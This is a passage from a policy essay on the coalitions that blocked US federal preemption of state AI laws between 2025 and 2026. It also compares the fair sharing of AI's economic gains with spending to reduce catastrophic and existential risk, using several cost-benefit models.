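The best test of these proposals is a coalition that formed for other reasons. Since 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws (override them with federal law). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports three attempts.

| Attempt | What it would have done | What happened |
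|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Defence bill for fiscal year 2026 | Banned state AI laws | The attempt failed |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Overridden state laws on how companies develop models for three years | The sponsors introduced a separate, narrower bill in July |

Supporters of the budget provision had a reasonable concern. In a June 2025 letter to Senate leaders, business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned that over 1,000 AI bills in states and cities that year would create a patchwork of rules. Companies that sell one product nationally would have to follow other states' rules even in a state that wanted none. But the provision would have removed the patchwork without replacing it, since Congress had no general AI law.

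The opposition was broad. CalMatters (2025) reports that it included the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. The Leadership Conference, which represents more than 240 civil and human rights organisations, sent senators a letter with over 50 signatures. Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds the House Freedom Caucus, a group of right-wing Republicans, and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

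Safety groups helped to organise the campaign. Encode AI, which had supported SB 1047, co-led a coalition of 77 organisations with the Young People's Alliance and two child-safety groups, according to one of those groups, Common Sense Media (2025). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety-focused group, also helped to organise the letter described in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The letter's lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota.

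This was close to what Stix and Maas had proposed. A page on the Senate Commerce Committee's website is titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. State legislators, for instance, objected to federal overreach and the danger to children's privacy. The groups didn't have to accept one another's reasons, because they were only asking Congress to remove a paragraph.

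The coalition against the moratorium nearly split just before it won. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy. She then agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) describes proposed exceptions for state laws on children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of people's names and likenesses. Groups that worked on these subjects could have accepted the exceptions and left the rest of the coalition to lose. But the exceptions applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics thought this condition would lead to years of litigation. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as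 compromise falls through*, other opponents said the compromise would still hurt consumers without a comprehensive federal law.

Blackburn then abandoned the deal herself, warning that the provision could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators and conservatives" (quoted in the forum post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*). By the end of the day the deal became public, she was leading an amendment to remove the whole provision, and the Senate passed the amendment at about 4:30 the next morning (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)). The margin exaggerates the coalition's strength, because once the deal had collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail. Republican governors who wanted to keep their own powers may also have influenced their party's senators more than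 any advocacy group did.

The forum poster thought that Blackburn rightly opposed the moratorium but worried about the wrong dangers, such as child safety. Many members of such a coalition probably think the same of each other privately. The disagreement did no harm here because nobody had to rank the dangers.

The coalition came back in November 2025, when more than 250 organisations opposed adding preemption to the defence bill. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress* lists Friends of the Earth and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025.

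The draft of June 2026 tested the coalition in a new way by offering safety groups something they wanted. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. States would have kept their powers over civil rights, labour and consumer privacy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption. He argued that state laws did far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, aimed at Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic sponsor.

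The AFL-CIO, America's main federation of unions, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, also opposed the preemption, even though the draft was written to spare the laws they care about most. So neither side accepted a deal at the other's expense. This is good evidence that the coalition rested on more than self-interest, but it isn't conclusive, because the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier safety that safety groups wanted to protect, and some opponents feared that the preemption would reach further in practice than its sponsors said.

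By December 2026, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The coalition had succeeded in protecting the states' right to legislate, but not the laws themselves. In May 2026, while the coalition was still winning in Washington, Colorado's legislature cut back its own law on AI discrimination under pressure from business and the Trump administration.

### The case against coalition

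Allies can block a bill more easily than they can write one, because they can oppose preemption for any reason, while a new law has to name the harms it covers. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for a federal law with binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), was signed by safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and by consumer and democracy groups such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause.

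These groups agreed on far more than opposition to a moratorium. But the letter is mostly about catastrophic and existential risk. It doesn't mention discrimination or jobs, and it mentions whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots only in a sentence about other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". No union signed it, and neither did the NAACP, the ACLU or the Leadership Conference. They may not have been asked, and a letter about frontier AI can't cover everything. Still, the coalition became narrower when it moved from opposing a moratorium to recommending what Congress should do.

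A social-impact group that signs such a letter risks co-optation, in which its name helps to pass a safety law that omits its own priorities. The campaigners who hope to turn concern about jobs into support for rules on every kind of AI risk have a similar plan, which could benefit workers only if the resulting law included something for them.

Safety groups also have reasons to hesitate. A broader bill gives more businesses reason to oppose it. Members of a broad coalition may also avoid saying what they believe. A researcher who thinks a popular bias test is useless, or that an ally's estimate of extinction risk is absurd, might keep quiet to avoid jeopardizing the next joint letter. Some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum essay thought this harm to honest reasoning was easy to underestimate.

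These are good arguments against merging organisations or requiring every group to support every demand, but weaker ones against temporary alliances on specific bills. Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, for example, say they take long-term risks seriously but want policy to be guided by accountability for AI rather than speculation about superintelligence. An organisation with that view could campaign with a safety group for mandatory audits and then argue with it about what the auditors should test.

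Both sides would learn more about each other from a harder choice than Congress has offered so far. The 2025 moratorium offered safety groups nothing, and the June 2026 draft threatened their own state laws. If a future bill set strict standards for frontier models, kept state laws on catastrophe, and overrode only state laws on hiring software, safety groups would have to decide whether to give up the standards they wanted in order to protect the other side's hiring laws.

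## How do questions of who benefits compare with catastrophic risk?

If a safety group were offered strict standards for frontier models in return for giving up another group's hiring laws, it would have to weigh a small chance of an enormous disaster against smaller but nearly certain harms. Economists and philosophers have several methods for such comparisons, but the results can differ greatly, mostly because of a few assumptions about how large the risk is and whose gains count.

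### Who has gained so far?

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion AI users after three years. Nearly 70 percent of them are in developing countries, although more than four-fifths of humanity lives there. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many poor ones about 5 percent do. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts use at 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the South, and finds that the gap is widening. Building AI doesn't guarantee wide use of it, though. The United States ranks 21st, at 31.3 percent, while the United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 percent.

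There are also gaps within countries. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI use is over twice as common among large firms as among firms overall. UNDP reports that women in South Asia are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone.

AI can also harm a country that hardly uses it. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, describes two gaps between rich and poor countries. Rich countries get most of the improvements in health, productivity and public services (the capability gap), and poor countries are less able to cope with disruption (the vulnerability gap). If a foreign company replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, for example, the Philippines has less money than a rich country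 to retrain the workers.

The evidence on jobs is patchy. UNDP says in its text that 75 percent of surveyed firms expect job losses alongside new roles, but a graphic puts the share facing losses at one in four, and neither figure is a count of jobs. UNDP also finds that women's employment is nearly twice as exposed to AI as men's, though exposure means only that AI can affect a job's tasks, not that the job will disappear. Schellekens cites American research suggesting that AI could hurt young workers in exposed occupations while benefiting older, more skilled workers.

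A larger shift would show up in labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025, that share had stayed at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so each percentage point that moved from workers to owners would be about $850 a year per American. The share could also stay stable while incomes shifted greatly among workers, for instance if senior engineers gained what clerks lost.

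Computing power is more concentrated than AI use. The United States and China hold 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to ИноСМИ's *Разрыв особенно велик* (2026), a Russian article about a Microsoft report of November 2025. A company in Nairobi can rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia, but it can't be sure of keeping that access if American policy changes.

A UN panel warned in July 2026 that AI's rapid spread may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that poor countries don't need to build the largest models because low-cost "small AI" can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Farmers already get better weather forecasts this way, and teachers get help with lessons. But the World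 Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions among the obstacles. The UN and the World Bank disagree less than these titles suggest, since the UN Development Programme also thinks governments can prevent inequality from worsening.

### The case for a just transition

In climate policy, a just transition means that coal miners shouldn't bear the cost of closing the mines. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI. It calls for societies to share AI's risks and benefits fairly as they adopt it, with special attention to groups that are already disadvantaged. The paper's claim that extinction headlines divert attention has little support from the survey experiments, but the case for fairness doesn't depend on that claim.

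Jecker and colleagues worry that AI developers overlook people who generate no data. In 2018, the average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lacked internet access, generated none. Jecker and colleagues also want AI's benefits, such as new antibiotics and better diagnosis, to be taken as seriously as its dangers. Halting development might prevent a disaster but would also deprive some patients of a cure.

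Jecker and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to halt AI over extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten human existence. People who worry most about AI reject that assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the existential risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI and about 0.1 percent each for nuclear war and climate change. Even if Jecker and colleagues are right, governments could become consistent by doing more about the other dangers.

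Critics of the focus on existential risk are less specific about remedies. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, calls for "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and for an economy that doesn't just extract people's data. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* suggests starting with work, because that is where most people will meet AI. It proposes that Britain's AI institute run workplace trials and involve unions.

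Schellekens matches policies to what a country can already do. The poorest countries would start with electricity, devices, AI that works offline, and a simple way to challenge decisions. Countries with more capacity would expand successful pilots and avoid dependence on one supplier. The richest countries would promote competition and share what they build.

A windfall clause would deal with money more directly. Suppose a company promises to give away a fifth of any annual profit above $500 billion. If it earned $600 billion, it would owe $20 billion, enough to give the poorest billion people $20 each. But competition could keep every company's profits below the threshold even while AI replaced many workers. Those workers would get nothing from the clause and would still need unemployment insurance or retraining.

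### Putting lives and dollars on one scale

Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. A programme that reduces this risk by a hundredth, to 0.99 percent, saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the original risk is a thousand times smaller, the same proportional reduction saves 800.

Whether 800 lives are worth the money depends on the alternative. If the programme costs $4 billion, it saves lives for $5,000 each in the first case and $5 million each in the second. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley) reports that the US Department of Transportation values saving an American life at $11.8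 million. At the lower risk, a donor choosing between the programme and bed nets would pick bed nets, but a government that valued everyone's life at the American rate would still approve the programme.

Distributional weights adjust for the fact that money matters more to poor people. Economists commonly assume logarithmic utility, which means that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. On this assumption, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone on $1,000 a year as to someone on $50,000. A transfer from the richer person to the poorer one would be worthwhile even if 97 percent of the money were lost. The $20 from the windfall clause would matter as much to the poorer person as $1,000 would to the richer one.

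These weights also affect the value of preventing deaths. Governments estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks, and poor people can't pay as much. Suppose this method gives $10 million for a person on $50,000 a year and proportionally less, $200,000, for a person on $1,000. Without weights, the poorer person's death counts for a fiftieth as much. Multiplying the poorer person's figure by 50 makes the two deaths count equally. Someone who wants a catastrophe in a poor country to count as much as one in a rich country therefore has a reason to accept weights that also favour sharing AI's gains.

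### The case without future generations

Longtermists often argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk. They make a more ordinary case that counts only American lives:

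1. Measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. These measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the low end of the government's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years.

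About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the measures pass the test even if benefits to everyone else are excluded.

The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but they don't demonstrate it. By their figures, the measures would break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so this cautious estimate of 0.1 points leaves little room for error. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would leave plenty of room.

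Their argument also supports spending on pandemic defences more firmly than spending on AI. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to defences against disease. They think the risk of another pandemic like Covid-19 is enough to justify those defences.

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. If everyone's life counts, spending $400 billion to cut catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives at $80,000 each, sixteen times the price of saving a life with bed nets. If the cut is 0.5 points, the price falls to $16,000. But bed-net charities couldn't spend $400 billion at close to today's price per life, so the comparison is more useful to a donor than to a government.

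### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should give up to reduce existential risk from AI. Official calculations put the value of an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. But a country can't count on buying that reduction in risk for $100,000 per person, because much of the spending may not work.

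Jones's main case therefore assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, which people can reduce during the ten years before the danger arrives. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. The table shows the best annual spending and how it changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
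|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar does more good than the consumption it replaces. At a risk of 0.1 percent it doesn't, so spending falls to zero. Spending also falls to zero at a risk of 1 percent if it is only one-fifth as effective.

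Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. The average partly reflects his choice to draw the risk evenly from between 0 and 2 percent. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is about as likely as an asteroid strike would get zero in nearly every simulation.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even if that risk is near the bottom of experts' estimates. Nobody can currently remove it completely, so the figure is better read as a measure of how bad the danger is than as a budget.

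Jones's model has a single average person, so it doesn't cover who should pay. One percent of GDP is about $850 per American. Under logarithmic utility, paying that amount hurts someone on $15,000 a year about ten times as much as someone on $150,000. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, which would put more of the cost on companies and their customers.

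The same model can be used to compare extinction with being left behind economically. UNDP thinks AI could raise annual growth by about two percentage points. A country that missed this boost for ten years would end up about 18 percent poorer than it could have been. If it stayed that far behind for another ten years, each person would lose about 1.8 years' income during that second decade. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at about 180 years' consumption, so a 1 percent risk of death is equivalent to losing about 1.8 years' consumption. The comparison is crude, especially because people in poor countries may value income differently, but it suggests that neither concern is trivial beside the other if the risk is 1 percent.

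People who gain little from AI are also exposed to any extinction risk it creates. If only 5 percent of a country's people use AI, most of the population faces that risk with little of the benefit. Fairness is therefore a reason to reduce catastrophic risk as well as to share benefits.

Governments don't seem to value lives the way these models do. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests Jones's approach against spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that spending about $3 billion reduced Americans' ten-year risk of a devastating strike by 0.0012 percentage points. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones uses for the same period. She suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since it benefits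 from a deflected asteroid either way. Low spending doesn't show how much governments should spend, though.

### Thorstad's objections

Many longtermists go further than Shulman and Thornley and claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts most of these longtermists' ethical assumptions but disputes their mathematics.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly a thousand. Yet reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in either case. When the risk is high, that reduction removes more percentage points of risk, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter.

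Thorstad then allows later centuries to be better than this one, perhaps because they have more people or better lives. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by one-tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
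| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Reducing the risk has astronomical value only when the risk is low, which is a problem for people who argue that it is high. They can resolve this by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils," after which the risk will fall sharply and stay low. Thorstad doubts this assumption. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from asteroids but probably not from a superintelligence that could follow them there.

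*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* applies similar reasoning to a proposed $250 billion programme against biological disasters. One of the original estimates, which assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme also works only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

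*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the constant annual risk of extinction could be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1 percent a year gives humanity about 1,000 more years on average, and a risk one-tenth as high gives about 10,000. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year would give the same average, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes the future more valuable than a middling estimate of the risk would suggest.

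In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden challenge longtermists by arguing that preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Saving someone from an ordinary disease can also have lasting effects, since that person may have descendants.

None of this much weakens Shulman and Thornley's argument. Thorstad concedes that his models give little reason to reject measures that are worthwhile for people alive today, and a tenth of a century of human life would still be an enormous benefit by any ordinary standard.

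### What the next dollar can achieve

Where extra money will do the most good depends on the size of a problem, its tractability (how much a given effort would reduce it), and its neglectedness (how little others are already doing about it).

Work on catastrophic risk receives little funding, which is a reason to prioritise it. Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety and alignment at close to zero percent of the world's GDP. In the United States, 1 percent of GDP would be about $290 billion a year, while Coefficient Giving plans to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026. The first few projects in a field are often the most valuable, so extra money could achieve a lot. But a field can also be small because nobody knows how to spend more money well, as in the simulations where Jones recommends spending nothing.

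Sharing AI's benefits is a much broader task, and parts of it are neglected too. Companies have more commercial reason to sell AI to offices in London than to build a voice service for poor farmers who speak a language with few speakers. Politicians also rarely propose compensating people who lose out, as Chueri and Törnberg found in parliamentary speeches.

Tractability is easier to assess for social programmes because people can measure the results. But evaluators haven't yet measured the results of many AI projects. UNDP reports that digital tools in Vietnam reach about 39 million farmers, but this doesn't show how much more those farmers earn. In *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, Davison (2026) reports that Iqbal Dhaliwal of J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, said at the Delhi summit that without measurement nobody knows which technology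 helps and which does harm. Safety researchers can test whether a method makes a model deceive people less often, but they can't observe whether it prevents extinction.

### Can small risks to many outweigh one person's claim?

All of these methods add up benefits across people, which some ethical views reject. At $10 million per life, the programme that reduces everyone's risk of death from 1 to 0.99 percent is worth $1,000 to each person. A disabled applicant who loses a $50,000 job because of an unfair test has a claim fifty times as large as any of theirs. The claims of eight billion people easily outweigh hers when added together, but none of those people could justify the policy to her individually, because each has a smaller claim than she does.

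Jecker and colleagues draw a similar idea from ubuntu, an African ethic in which people have value through their membership of a community. Under this ethic, it may be wrong to impose a sacrifice on one member to help many, because membership gives each person exceptional value. They think ubuntu also permits some partiality towards people alive now. In their view, if AI ended humanity, it wouldn't wrong the people who would otherwise have come to exist. Thorstad mentions other grounds for putting present people first, including duties to repair past injustice.

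These views don't always favour the applicant. If AI imposes a 1 percent risk of death on everyone, eliminating that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, twice the value of her job. Each person could also object that nobody asked for their consent. The eight billion people who would die have a complaint even if people who never exist have none.

Choosing one priority doesn't always mean sacrificing someone. A legislature that repealed the applicant's protection to win votes for a frontier-model law would take something from her, but a foundation that funded pandemic defences instead of bias tests would not, unless it had already promised to help her. Rights therefore limit what governments may trade away more strictly than where donors send their money.

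### What does the public put first?

The five-country survey and the American message test of 2025 both found that people in rich countries tend to put familiar problems first. The evidence from elsewhere is older and covers general attitudes more than priorities. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, in which 54 percent of people thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 52 percent said such products made them nervous. Nervousness was highest in mainly English-speaking countries and lowest in Japan, South Korea and eastern Europe. A 2020 Pew survey found that most of the publics surveyed in Asia and the Pacific thought AI was good for society. This optimism is consistent with putting access to AI first, but neither survey had people choose between access and protection from catastrophe.

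At the Delhi summit, Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance told Davison that many countries in the Global South start from their development priorities. She also said she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down. Her comments show that someone can want both fairer access and more caution, though one expert's view can't be taken as public opinion.

Jecker and colleagues also cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, whose worries they contrast with concern about extinction. In the poll, 69 percent worried that AI tools would lead researchers to rely on patterns without understanding them, and 58 percent worried that results could entrench bias. But the poll was about AI's use in science, so the scientists unsurprisingly named problems with research.

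Even a clear ranking might not show what people would pay for. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. The government spends about $300 million a year on it, less than a dollar per American. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, and they might answer differently if they had to choose between safer AI and a larger pension.

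### Which disagreements are about values?

Thorstad and the longtermists he criticises mostly disagree about probabilities. He grants for the sake of argument that future lives count and that benefits add up across people, then asks how long humanity is likely to survive. Better evidence about future risks could in principle settle that dispute. Evidence could also show whether safety spending works, which determines whether the optimal budget in Jones's model is large or zero.

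How much more a dollar should count for a poor person than for a rich one is mainly a question of values, as is whether many small risks can outweigh one person's large loss. Economists can measure how happiness changes with income, but not how much weight a government should give those changes.

Some of the numbers combine facts with values. A survey can establish what Americans will pay for safer cars, but using that amount as the value of a life is a moral choice. The discount rate also combines the two, because people may discount future benefits based on the probability that they never arrive or because they value the future less. Lowering the rate from 7 percent to 3 raises the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case from $646 billion to about $945 billion.

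Critics of longtermism sometimes treat a disagreement about probabilities as one about values. Jecker and colleagues object to putting future people ahead of present ones, but someone who cares only about present people should still spend heavily on AI safety if Jones's main assumptions are right, and someone who cares equally about every future generation might spend very little if nothing we can do would reduce the risk. The size of the risk matters just as much to a poor country deciding between safety and growth. In the rough comparison above, a 1 percent risk of extinction was about as bad for its citizens as falling 18 percent behind for a decade. If the risk is 0.001 percent, falling that far behind is about a thousand times worse than the risk.
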